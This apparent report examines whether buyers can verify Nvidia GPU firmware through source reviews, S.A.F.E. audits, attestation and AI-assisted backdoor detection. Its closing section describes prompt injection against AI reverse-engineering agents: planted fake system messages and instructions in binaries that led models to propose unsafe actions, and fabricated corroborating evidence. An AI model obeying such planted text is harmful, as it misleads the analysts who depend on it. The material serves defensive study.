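Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first transparency center in Zurich in 2018, after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Visitors can read the product's source code, updates and threat detection rules. They can also compile the code and compare the result with the version that customers download, which is a better test than reading the code alone.

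No government is known to have published findings from these visits comparable to the British reports. It is hard to tell from this whether officials found serious flaws, because a government that found one might tell the vendor privately or keep it for its own spies to use. Officials on a visit of a few days also have much less time than the Banbury analysts had.

Kaspersky had opened its source code to outside review, but the US Commerce Department still banned US sales of its software in 2024, partly because the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate and because Kaspersky could send malicious updates to customers. A source review addresses neither concern, and a foreign government could make the same argument about Nvidia and the US government.

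### Independent firmware review under OCP S.A.F.E.

In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), a nonprofit through which large data-center operators share hardware designs, launched a program for reviewing firmware. Its name is Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement, or S.A.F.E. OCP expected it to reduce duplicate audits, since one outside review could serve many customers. A typical review works like this:

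1. The device maker hires a security company that OCP has approved. Atredis Partners was one of the first three.
2. The two agree on a threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks that the review will consider.
3. The reviewers examine the firmware. The deepest level of review covers physical attacks on the chip and, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), should ideally include the circuit design.
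4. The reviewers write a confidential full report and a short one for publication, which they sign digitally.
5. When the firmware changes, they can review the changes instead of starting again.

The short report gives the firmware's hash, so customers can check that their own file is the version the report covers. An October 2024 revision of OCP's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) added support for manifests, or lists of files, which should suit GPUs because their firmware comes as several images.

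A hash identifies a binary, so reviewers who read only the source code still rely on the vendor's word that the binary was built from it. Analysts at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury did so for years.

NCC Group, another approved reviewer, says that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result and shows only that someone carried out a review in a standard way. A companion set of OCP requirements, S.O.L.I.D., gives reviewers specific criteria to check against. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* advises vendors to start the review before the product is finished, so that they can fix problems and get a "clean short form report". A short list of issues may therefore mean either that the firmware was good from the start or that the vendor fixed it before the final report.

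For a buyer who distrusts the vendor, the most important part of a source review is its threat model, which should include the device maker and anyone who could compel it. If the threat model covers only outside attackers and dishonest data-center staff, the reviewers may treat an undocumented command that only Nvidia can send as normal.

The firmware with the clearest public record under S.A.F.E. is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for use inside larger chips. NCC Group (2023) reviewed its fixed boot code, the first replaceable code and the main firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review, and the Caliptra team fixed every issue they reported. NCC Group confirms that this was a S.A.F.E. review and that the short report is public.

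The Caliptra review doesn't cover the GSP, because an H100 runs on different firmware. OCP's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs among the devices found in modern data centers, but that doesn't mean anyone has reviewed a particular GPU's firmware. Nvidia's work on Caliptra also isn't evidence that it has submitted its own closed firmware for review. A buyer can ask Nvidia for the short report on a specific release and compare the hash in it with the firmware's. If Nvidia can't supply a matching report, the buyer should treat the firmware as unreviewed.

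### What a GPU review would need

A useful review of Nvidia's closed software would have to avoid the problems that the British analysts ran into. Its main requirements are:

| Requirement | What it means for an Nvidia GPU | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete source | The user-mode driver, compute libraries, ptxas, and firmware for the GSP and every other processor on the chip, including fixed boot code | Reviewers read a subset, as they did in Banbury, and miss code that runs |
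| Build tools | The exact compilers, scripts and settings, so that reviewers can compile each file and compare everything except the signature | Reviewers can't tell whether they read the code that Nvidia ships |
| Hardware descriptions | Manuals for registers, instructions and internal commands, and ideally the circuit design of the security processors | A line that writes to an unexplained register could adjust a fan or open GPU memory to a network card |
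| Free choice of targets | The right to pick any product, version or component | The vendor steers reviewers away from the parts that matter |
| Repeat reviews | Source and build tools for each new release before customers install it | The findings apply only to old software |

Reviewers should try to compile the code on the first day. If files are missing, the build will usually fail or the compiled binary will differ from Nvidia's, so reviewers can find out that the delivery is incomplete before they spend months reading it. Reviewers also need a compiler that has passed a test for Thompson's attack.

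The work would be substantial. An Nvidia chipset has 10 to 40 small control processors. If the firmware for each took as long to review as Caliptra, the total would be

10 × 30 = 300 to 40 × 30 = 1,200 person-days,

or about one and a half to six years of work for one person. This is probably too low, because the GSP's firmware is far larger than Caliptra's, and the estimate leaves out the user-mode driver, the compute libraries and the hardware. But even ten times as much would be 60 person-years at most, which a team the size of the Banbury center could finish in under two years. That is affordable for a government or a company that spends billions on GPUs.

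Keeping up with new releases may be harder than the first review, because Nvidia would issue many new drivers in those two years. Reviewers could read only what changed in each release, which works best if Nvidia limits the number of versions and documents its changes well. AI models could also do much of the reading, though Nvidia would have to agree to their use on its code.

A GPU review might go better than Huawei's in one respect, because Nvidia's engineering seems more disciplined than what the analysts found at Huawei. Nvidia already publishes the source for its kernel-mode driver and uses formal proof for some firmware. Before paying for a review, a buyer should ask whether Nvidia can reproduce its own firmware builds.

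### Trade secrets, security and bargaining power

Nvidia has good reasons to refuse a source review. Its compute libraries and compiler give it much of its advantage over AMD and Huawei, and a competitor could learn a great deal from the source code. Huawei had similar worries, and Britain accommodated them. According to Verdict, a UK minister cited the protection of Huawei's intellectual property when discussing the arrangements for the center that reviewed its code. Huawei's security team had to approve the building before it could hold the source code. The published reports mention no leak of that code.

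The trade-secret argument is also weaker for firmware than for the libraries, because most of the firmware manages the chip and has little to do with what makes its matrix multiplication fast. An owner can replace many of Nvidia's compute kernels or check their machine code, but can't replace the signed firmware. A buyer with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for the firmware source first and let Nvidia keep the cuBLAS source secret.

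The security objection is harder to answer, because reviewers who find a flaw can use it before the vendor fixes it. The British center normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it withheld the details of one nationally significant vulnerability from Huawei while Britain protected its networks. That was reasonable for Britain, but it meant that an intelligence agency knew about a flaw in Huawei's product and Huawei didn't. Nvidia would take a much bigger risk if it let Chinese officials read its firmware, since the same firmware runs in American data centers. It might also need a US export license to show them chip designs.

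Keeping the source code secret doesn't remove this risk, because skilled attackers can study the binaries anyway. Having the source would make their job easier, though, which is a good reason to choose reviewers carefully. An independent company working in a secure room and reporting flaws to Nvidia first would be safer for Nvidia than a foreign intelligence agency. But a foreign state may not consider that company independent enough if Nvidia hired it and the US government could pressure it.

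Whether a vendor agrees to a source review probably depends more on bargaining power than on any of these arguments. Huawei paid for the Banbury center because it wanted to sell to British operators, who could buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead. Most buyers of Nvidia GPUs compete for a limited supply and have no equally good alternative, so Nvidia can refuse a request that Huawei couldn't. A regulator can ask for more than a buyer can, but if it blocks sales until Nvidia agrees, its country's AI companies will go without the chips.

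The largest American cloud companies have the most influence over Nvidia, since each spends billions of dollars a year on its hardware. Microsoft already promotes S.A.F.E. as a way to publish short review results. If the cloud companies required a S.A.F.E. report on the firmware of every GPU they bought, smaller buyers could check their own firmware against the same hashes at almost no cost. But American companies have less reason than foreign ones to worry about a kill switch ordered by the US government, and may not insist on a threat model that includes it.

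## What attestation proves about a running GPU

A source review, even with a reproducible build, can't show which firmware a GPU in a rack is running. Attestation addresses this with a report signed by the chip. Nvidia offers it mainly as part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the server's operator.

### From a fused key to a signed report

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting the kernel-mode driver and Nvidia's open-source attestation tools as they ran. It works like this:

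1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret device key into the chip. Every GPU gets a different key, which nobody can change later. Nvidia also issues a certificate, or signed statement, that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing hashes. It mixes some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
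3. A verifier, which is a program in the customer's protected virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the kernel-mode driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The chain ends at the root certificate, which Nvidia signs with its own key.
4. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses one it already has, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false root. It checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
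5. The verifier requests a report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component or setting, and gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks the signatures on them and compares them with the records.
7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

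The verifier also sends a random number with its request, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a check that the report contains the same number. Without this check, someone could record a good report, change the firmware and send the old report again.

Nvidia lists reference values for firmware, hardware settings, microcode that the driver loads, and some of the GPU's state during start-up and operation. It doesn't list compute kernels. To check software in the virtual machine, the customer needs a separate report from the server's main processor. Intel's version of confidential computing, TDX, signs a measurement of the virtual machine at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). That measurement would cover a user-mode driver stored in the measured image, but not a compute kernel that arrives later over the network.

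### What a pass leaves open

Nvidia describes a successful check as proof that the "GPU hardware is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". That is fair if the chip's keys are still secret and its boot code reports accurately. But authentic firmware can be harmful. If Nvidia put a preset shutdown date in the GSP's firmware and published the matching hash, the GPU would pass every check until the day it stopped working. The hash would stay the same after that date because the code wouldn't have changed.

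The owner also has to trust the chip's fixed boot code to measure the firmware correctly. A vendor could design that code to report the approved hash while loading different firmware, and the signature would still be valid.

Nvidia could also certify a key that isn't inside a GPU at all. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains that in confidential computing generally, nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. They couldn't necessarily decrypt what a genuine machine was already processing, but they could add a fake machine to a network. This is a bigger danger to a company that rents GPUs it has never seen than to an owner who can walk into the building and count them.

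Attestation is more useful against people other than the vendor. If a thief stole Nvidia's firmware signing key, the GPU would accept the thief's firmware. But the firmware's hashes wouldn't match the reference values, so it should fail attestation unless the thief could also sign false reference values. Gu and colleagues found that the reference value files have their own certificate chain. The same check makes it harder for a rogue Nvidia employee to slip unapproved firmware to one customer.

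Attestation could also make a targeted update riskier for Nvidia. If the company built special firmware for one buyer, it would have to publish the new reference values, where others could see them, or give that buyer a different file from everyone else's. Owners in different countries could detect a different file by comparing the ones they receive for the same version. This wouldn't help if Nvidia gave the special firmware to everyone, or if the chip's boot code reported false measurements.

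### Why Nvidia holds every role

Nvidia designs the chip, installs its secret key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. This is practical because the manufacturer is best placed to give each chip a secret before anyone else handles it. Nvidia also generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, so it knows the right hashes before any customer does.

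Customers rely on Nvidia to tell them which measurements are acceptable, as an incident with Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, shows. Nvidia repaired some of these GPUs by permanently turning off faulty memory channels, which changed their measurements. According to Nvidia, driver versions before r550.127.05 didn't recognize the change, so the repaired GPUs could fail attestation even though they were genuine. Nvidia told customers to upgrade and said the failures weren't a security problem. That explanation is plausible, but customers had no independent list of acceptable measurements to check it against.

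Concentrating these roles in one company is reasonable for the problem confidential computing was built to solve. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the technology separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. The chip vendor is the trusted party in this arrangement, which wasn't designed for owners who suspect the vendor.

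### The calls to Nvidia's servers

A verifier normally contacts two Nvidia services, and a third if the customer wants Nvidia to do the checking:

| Service | What the verifier sends | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status (OCSP) | Identifiers of the certificates | "Good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each, with a period of validity |
| Reference values (RIM) | Driver and VBIOS versions | Signed files of expected measurements |
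| Remote verification (NRAS) | The GPU's report and certificates | A signed token with the result |

A local verifier needs only the certificate and reference services, because it makes the comparison itself. Nvidia's documentation labels the remote option *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That option may be the safest for a customer who trusts Nvidia and worries that someone has tampered with a local verifier, but it is the worst choice for a customer who distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia both supplies the evidence and judges it.

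Attestation also gives Nvidia information about the cluster. Nvidia's privacy notice says it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and deletes the data when it no longer needs it to run the service, fix faults or maintain security. If 10,000 GPUs each attest directly once a day, Nvidia receives 10,000 records a day showing which chips are running and the network addresses they connect from, much as it would from a location check.

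Nvidia can also limit access to the services. It announced that from August 15, 2025, customers would need a key from Nvidia to use them, and that it would slow down requests without one. The terms of Nvidia's free research tier don't allow production use.

Revocation deserves the most attention from a buyer worried about a kill switch. Revoking a GPU's certificate doesn't turn the chip off, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device and obtain a replacement. But the owner's own software may reject the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that halts a virtual machine's launch and leaves its disk encrypted if attestation fails. If Nvidia revoked the certificates of every GPU in such a cluster, the owner couldn't launch new jobs until someone changed the attestation policy.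 The owner of such a cluster should have a tested way to override the check.

### Verifying without a connection

An air-gapped cluster can't make these calls, but it can use saved copies of the data. Reference values are ordinary signed files, and an owner who pins one firmware version needs only the files for that version. An IETF wiki page shows that Nvidia's service also has reference values for some Nvidia network cards and switches, so the owner can save those too.

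Certificate status is harder to save, because each response expires. An offline verifier can accept an old response, but it can't detect that Nvidia has since revoked a certificate, perhaps because someone extracted the key from a GPU. This is a small risk for an owner who bought the chips directly and keeps them in a guarded building, but a much larger one for a regulator checking someone else's cluster remotely, since the operator might have extracted the key. Working offline also stops the daily reports to Nvidia and delays the effect of any revocation, both of which help an owner who distrusts the company.

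Nvidia sells a version of this arrangement called Trust Outpost, which its *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-site store of reference values and certificate status for air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. Intel's verification service can check Nvidia's evidence with a local program, but Intel notes that the program still depends on Nvidia's service for reference values and certificate status. Both products reduce how often a cluster contacts Nvidia, but the customer still has no other source for the data.

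### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

Confidential computing relies on protected environments called trusted execution environments, or TEEs. In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs in server processors. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to Intel (2025). In October, TEE.fail extended WireTap to current servers with DDR5.

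The attack uses a device that sits between a memory module and the server's motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. An earlier team had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal something about the contents. These patterns let the researchers recover a key that Intel uses to vouch for a processor's attestations. Intel's service still rated the machine as trustworthy, and the machine was fully updated.

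With that key they could sign a report claiming that any software was running in a protected virtual machine. The same key also let them undermine GPU attestation without extracting one from a GPU. Customers rely on the main processor to connect a GPU's report to a particular machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor". Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no protection.

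Some systems bind the two reports by putting the GPU's report inside the one the processor signs. This stops an ordinary attacker from combining reports from different machines. It wouldn't stop someone with the stolen Intel key, who could sign a new processor report containing the borrowed GPU report.

Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in current processors with a microcode update, so they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for some time.

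Customers have started to check where the hardware is instead. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the processor's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that the data center's operator vouches for. An attacker with a server at home can't easily supply the module's evidence. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting such location checks or accepting only particular processors they know are in secure buildings.

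TEE.fail poses little risk to an owner who controls the building, since the attacker needs to open the server. It poses more risk to renters and foreign regulators, because the operator of a distant cluster could use it to deceive them. The attack also shows that attestation depends heavily on keeping the signing keys secret. A person with $1,000 of equipment could produce false reports that passed as genuine, and a chip maker that kept copies of its keys could do the same without opening the server.

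### Caliptra and its limits

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that NCC Group reviewed, is the most developed alternative to a closed one. Its circuit design and firmware are public. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of which handle cryptography and keys. At roughly four transistors per gate, Caliptra has less than 0.01% as many transistors as an H100, which has 80 billion.

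Caliptra derives its keys in much the same way as Nvidia's system. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how fixed boot code checks and measures the next stage of firmware, then combines the measurement with a secret unique to the chip, so changed firmware gets different keys. Reviewers can confirm all of this from Caliptra's source code, which they can't do for an H100. The paper also reports bugs in Caliptra.

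But Caliptra often depends on the rest of the chip for information about what code is running. The specification *Caliptra*, from CHIPS Alliance, the open hardware group that hosts the project, requires the surrounding chip to send Caliptra measurements (hashes) of the code it starts. If a GPU's closed boot code sends a false hash, Caliptra will sign it. Newer versions can load and check more of the chip's firmware themselves, which reduces this dependence.

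The specification also leaves out how the factory builds the block into silicon and how the manufacturer installs the block's secret. A buyer who reads the published circuit design still doesn't know whether the delivered chip matches it or whether someone kept a copy of the secret.

Nvidia and AMD also help govern the project. According to slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the technical committee consists of the four founding companies, and major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, Nvidia could not force through or block a major change alone. Anyone can also examine the changes, which is better protection than the voting rule.

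### Outside reviewers and owner-held keys

An owner could configure its verifier to accept a GPU only if the GPU's measurements match both Nvidia's reference values and the hashes in a S.A.F.E. reviewer's signed report. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, argues that this combination "removes trust in a single entity". The owner would no longer rely on Nvidia alone to approve the firmware, but the evidence that the GPU is running it would still come from Nvidia's chip and keys. The reviewer would also have to publish hashes in the form that the chip reports, which may differ from a hash of the firmware file on disk.

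A vendor that won't show its source to reviewers might accept automated checks. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a build program and an audit program inside protected environments, which then sign the expected hashes and the audit's results. The customer gets reference values without having to trust the developer or see its code. The customer must still trust the maker of the processor that runs these programs, so Nvidia's firmware would have to be built and audited on another company's hardware. The results could show that the firmware passed a particular set of checks and that the hash belongs to the source those checks examined, but the GPU's own report would still depend on Nvidia.

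Caliptra also supports the owner countersignature that would stop a vendor from replacing firmware without the owner's approval. Its specification describes firmware updates that need signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, and CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* shows a file format with fields for both parties' keys and signatures. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that ships in Chromebooks, also lets owners install their own keys. *Ownership Transfer*, from the OpenTitan documentation, explains how the chip's maker or previous owner can approve a new owner's key.

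Owners may also want certificates that the vendor can't revoke. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification from Google and AMD engineers that lets a data center issue its own identity certificates to its hardware. The chip creates a new key pair and proves that the pair belongs to a device with a known identity and known firmware. The owner then signs a certificate for the public key. After that, routine checks could run entirely on the owner's servers. Enrolment still starts from the identity that the manufacturer gave the chip, and the new private key stays inside the manufacturer's silicon.

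### What shipping accelerators have

Few of these features have clearly reached the accelerators used for training. In *Caliptra*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote early on that it expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in nearly every chip they bought for their data centers. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" in 2025 but didn't name an accelerator that contains it. MacDonald and colleagues say Caliptra now ships in production, but they don't name a GPU either.

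AMD has publicly done more than Nvidia on firmware review and attestation. In 2023 it was among the first companies to prototype a published S.A.F.E. report, for its MI300X GPU. Converge Digest reported that AMD's next major series, the MI400, would support the Open Compute Project's attestation standard. When the series launched in July 2026, AMD (2026) mentioned secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but not Caliptra or owner signatures. A buyer would have to ask whether the chips include either one, and whether a reviewer has signed a report for the firmware being offered.

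The H100's attestation relies on Nvidia's own keys, certificates and reference values, and in the documented boot process the chip never requires the owner's signature.

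## How often planted or known flaws are found in experiments

An owner can use attestation to check which firmware a GPU is running, but someone still has to read that firmware and notice anything that shouldn't be there. Researchers can measure how well reviewers do this by giving them code with known flaws and counting how many they find. This gives an estimate of *p*, the probability that one review catches a particular backdoor, and so of the risk a vendor would take by planting one. The published tests used web servers, open-source security firmware and small test chips, so their detection rates apply only roughly to Nvidia's products.

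### Backdoors planted in server programs

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find a backdoor in a program without its source code. The team, from the software company Quesma, wrote backdoors by hand into four open-source network programs. Each agent received only the compiled program and reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra, which translates machine code into rough C. It had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it.

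The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 44%. The models as a group raised false alarms on 28% of programs with no backdoor.

One backdoor, in the web server lighttpd, ran any command that arrived in an undocumented field of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing, so it checked which of the server's libraries could start other programs. It found one and traced this ability to a function with "debug header" in its name, though a vendor would presumably choose a less revealing name.

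The backdoor in dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to computers on a network, was even simpler. Seven lines of C took the contents of a made-up option in a network message and ran them as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and noted that it launched a command shell, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running an administrator's scripts. It didn't check where the command came from. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake, especially if the vendor puts its backdoor next to a similar real feature.

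A model could be just as confident about a false alarm as about a real flaw. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would execute whatever a user typed as the value of a timing option. The source code reads that value as a number and never executes it.

The backdoors were also easy ones. Grabowski and colleagues didn't deliberately tangle the code to hide them, and thought a skilled human could spot them fairly quickly. Both examples had to call one of the few functions that start other programs, which gives a reviewer an obvious place to look. A backdoor in GPU firmware might only write a value to an undocumented register, which the firmware does constantly for ordinary reasons. The detection rate for a careful vendor's backdoor is therefore probably lower than 49%.

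Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's running list of results, now covers 26 models and 33 tasks but none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it may understate what current AI can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro now matches Claude Opus 4.6 at 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. Scores have risen quickly, since a leading model from March 2025 found only 21%. But newer models don't always do better, and GPT-5.4, also at its highest reasoning setting, found just 18%.

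In *CrackMeBench*, a related test that includes slightly newer models, David and Gervais (2026) asked agents to work out which password or key a small program would accept. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly written puzzles, with five minutes for each, but only 3 of 8 from public collections. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 of the new puzzles and 2 of the public ones. The task is in one respect easier than looking for a backdoor, because the agent knows that the program contains a check and can test its answer. The new puzzles were also tiny, with at most 54 lines of source code.

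### What one scan result is worth

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that a program contains a backdoor, and scans it with an agent that finds 49% of backdoors and raises false alarms on 28% of clean programs. (The 28% is an average over many models, so this agent is a composite.) Out of 10,000 such programs, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would be clean. The agent would flag 49 of the first group and 2,772 of the second, which gives

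probability of a backdoor after an alarm = 49 ÷ (49 + 2,772) ≈ 1.7%

probability after a clean report = 51 ÷ (51 + 7,128) ≈ 0.7%

Neither result should change the owner's mind much. The table shows what happens with fewer false alarms, still starting from 1%:

| Backdoors found | False alarms on clean programs | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 28% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
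| 46% | 1% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 49% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The second row is a cautious reading of GPT-5.2-Codex's results. The model raised no false alarms, but only some of the 33 tasks use clean programs, so a model with a true rate of 1% could easily have raised none. The third row uses the false-alarm rate that Grabowski and colleagues would want from practical malware detection.

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm far more convincing but hardly changes how convincing a clean report is, which depends mainly on how many backdoors the agent misses. For a clean report to lower the owner's estimate of the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.1%, the agent would have to find about 90% of backdoors, however few false alarms it raised.

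False alarms are also easier to deal with than missed backdoors, because a human expert can examine the flagged function and decide whether it is a real backdoor, whereas a miss gives the expert nothing to examine. At a false-alarm rate of 28%, a hundred clean files would produce about 28 alarms, which would be tedious to review but manageable for someone who owns a training cluster.

### Known bugs in open firmware

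MacDonald and colleagues ran a similar test on source code. Their system, Mjolnir, looks for security bugs in open root-of-trust projects, including Caliptra. It works in stages:

1. One agent reads the project and summarizes its design. The others receive this summary and a threat model of at most 90 lines.
2. A separate agent examines each source file and proposes bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicates.
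4. A skeptical reviewer rejects proposals that the code doesn't support.
5. For each surviving bug, an agent tries to write a test that triggers it.
6. The reviewer checks the bug again, along with the test.

The researchers collected 34 security bugs that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed since April 2026, after the training data of the two Gemini models ended. They then ran Mjolnir on a version of the code from before the fixes:

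| Type of bug | Total | Found with Gemini 4 Argon | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published as a security vulnerability | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without a public advisory | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Missing extra protection, such as erasing a secret after use | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 17 | 10 |

A single agent working without Mjolnir's stages found at most 12 bugs with Argon, the stronger model, and 7 with Flash.

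The skeptical review kept false alarms low, but it also discarded some real bugs. With Flash, the file-reading agents found 18 of the 34 bugs, and the reviewer dismissed 8 of those as false or harmless. With Argon, it dismissed 2 of 19. An inspector looking for a backdoor might prefer to keep the doubtful findings and have experts check them.

Maintainers also confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings, across six projects or parts of projects, as previously unknown security bugs. Of these findings, 37 came from repeated scans of the same firmware and include some bugs more than once. The new bugs don't show that NCC Group was careless in its 2023 review, because developers have written a lot of Caliptra code since then.

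One of the 34 known bugs resembles a flaw that an owner would fear in a GPU. Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking who had sent them or which memory address they specified, so unprivileged code could read or write memory directly. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the bug.

Even experts often disagreed about what counts as a bug. Pairs of Caliptra maintainers who judged the same findings (56 in total) agreed only 51% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. One maintainer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, and another about whether a required protection was missing. A vendor and a suspicious customer could disagree even more.

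### Reading source and reading binaries

Mjolnir's best result of 50% and BinaryAudit's 49% come from very different tasks. BinaryAudit's agents looked for crude backdoors in machine code, while Mjolnir's agents had the source code and documentation and looked for subtle mistakes made by professional security engineers. Neither project tested the same model on the same flaws in both source code and machine code, which would be the fairest comparison.

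Reviewers will probably still do better with source code, because compilation removes most names and comments and rearranges the code for speed. Mjolnir's results also depended on knowing what the designers intended. When it scanned Caliptra's runtime firmware three times using Flash and the threat model, maintainers confirmed all 24 findings that survived review. Without the threat model, the share of correct findings fell to 76%.

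OpenTitan, another of the projects, shows why it helps to know what the designers intended. Its code represents "true" and "false" by the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that an attacker who disturbs a single bit can't turn one into the other. It also checks some values twice in a row. A reviewer with the documentation recognizes these as protections, but someone reading only the machine code sees unexplained constants and redundant tests, and a hidden trigger might look the same.

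AI review of source code is also cheap, and getting access to the code is a much bigger obstacle than paying for the review. One scan of Caliptra's 12,500-line runtime firmware with Argon cost about $31 and took under two hours. At that rate, a million lines would cost roughly $2,500.

For a buyer today, Mjolnir's results are the better guide to Nvidia's kernel-mode driver, and BinaryAudit's to the closed user-mode driver, which is ordinary CPU code that Ghidra can decompile. Neither is a good guide to compute kernels or GSP firmware, which are harder to analyze.

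### Why ten scans are not ten independent chances

If each scan had an independent 49% chance of finding a backdoor, ten scans would find it with probability

1 − 0.51^10 ≈ 99.9%.

But suppose the agent finds half of all backdoors 98% of the time and never recognizes the other half. It still finds 49% on the first scan, but only 50% after ten scans. An owner can't tell from an overall success rate which of these situations applies.

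In BinaryAudit's tests on two clean programs, two models gave the same answer every time they scanned a given program. Quesma's *dnsmasq backdoor detect negative* reports that Gemini 3 Pro raised a false alarm on an unaltered copy of dnsmasq in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* reports that on a clean copy of the load balancer Sozu, Claude Sonnet 4 raised a false alarm in every run, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. Each model was right about one of the two programs, but repeating the scans would not have corrected its error on the other.

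Mjolnir's scans varied more. In five runs on the same firmware with Flash, it reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and 3 in all five, so repeating the scan was useful. Changing the model also helped, since 36 of the 44 issues found across three models were each reported by only one model. But Mjolnir found none of the seven missing protections with either Gemini model. Both models also missed ten of the other known bugs, mostly because finding them required checking an outside standard or knowing which hardware settings survive a reset.

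More effort doesn't necessarily help a model with a flaw it can't understand. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and recorded where each attempt failed. On the hard puzzles, agents could usually recover the program's structure but couldn't work out what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded when the agents had a larger budget or were told to reason for longer.

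An owner who can afford ten scans should therefore vary the models and tools, and give each scan a different question. For example, one agent could list everything that reads the clock while another traces every path from the network card to memory. The owner should also spend some of the budget on human reviewers.

A vendor can test backdoors against public AI models, as it can with other public analysis tools, and keep only one that none of them finds. The owner's chance of finding it with the same models may be close to zero, even if those models score well on a benchmark. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to do this, and suggest that defenders will need private models that attackers can't test against.

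### Code written to mislead the analyst

An attacker can also put text in a program to influence the AI that reads it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) mentions Mac malware that carries 3.5 kilobytes of fake system messages meant to steer an AI analyst away from its task.

In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro tested such tricks by planting instructions in the text of 20 programs, where a reverse-engineering tool would display them, and giving the programs to two models. In 35 of 40 cases, the models proposed the unsafe action that the instructions called for, compared with none of the 40 cases with clean versions of the programs. Marking the program's text as untrusted data reduced the 35 cases to 15. A check outside the model, which allowed only actions that the human analyst had authorized, blocked the remaining 15.

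The second trick exploits the habit of looking for corroboration. Santos-Grueiro planted misleading evidence that several analysis tools would each report in their own format. The system accepted a claim once it had enough supporting records. When it combined the tools' reports, it accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. When it grouped records that came from the same place in the program, it rejected all 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones. Three tools that display the same string provide only one piece of evidence, and the same may be true of three scans by the same model.

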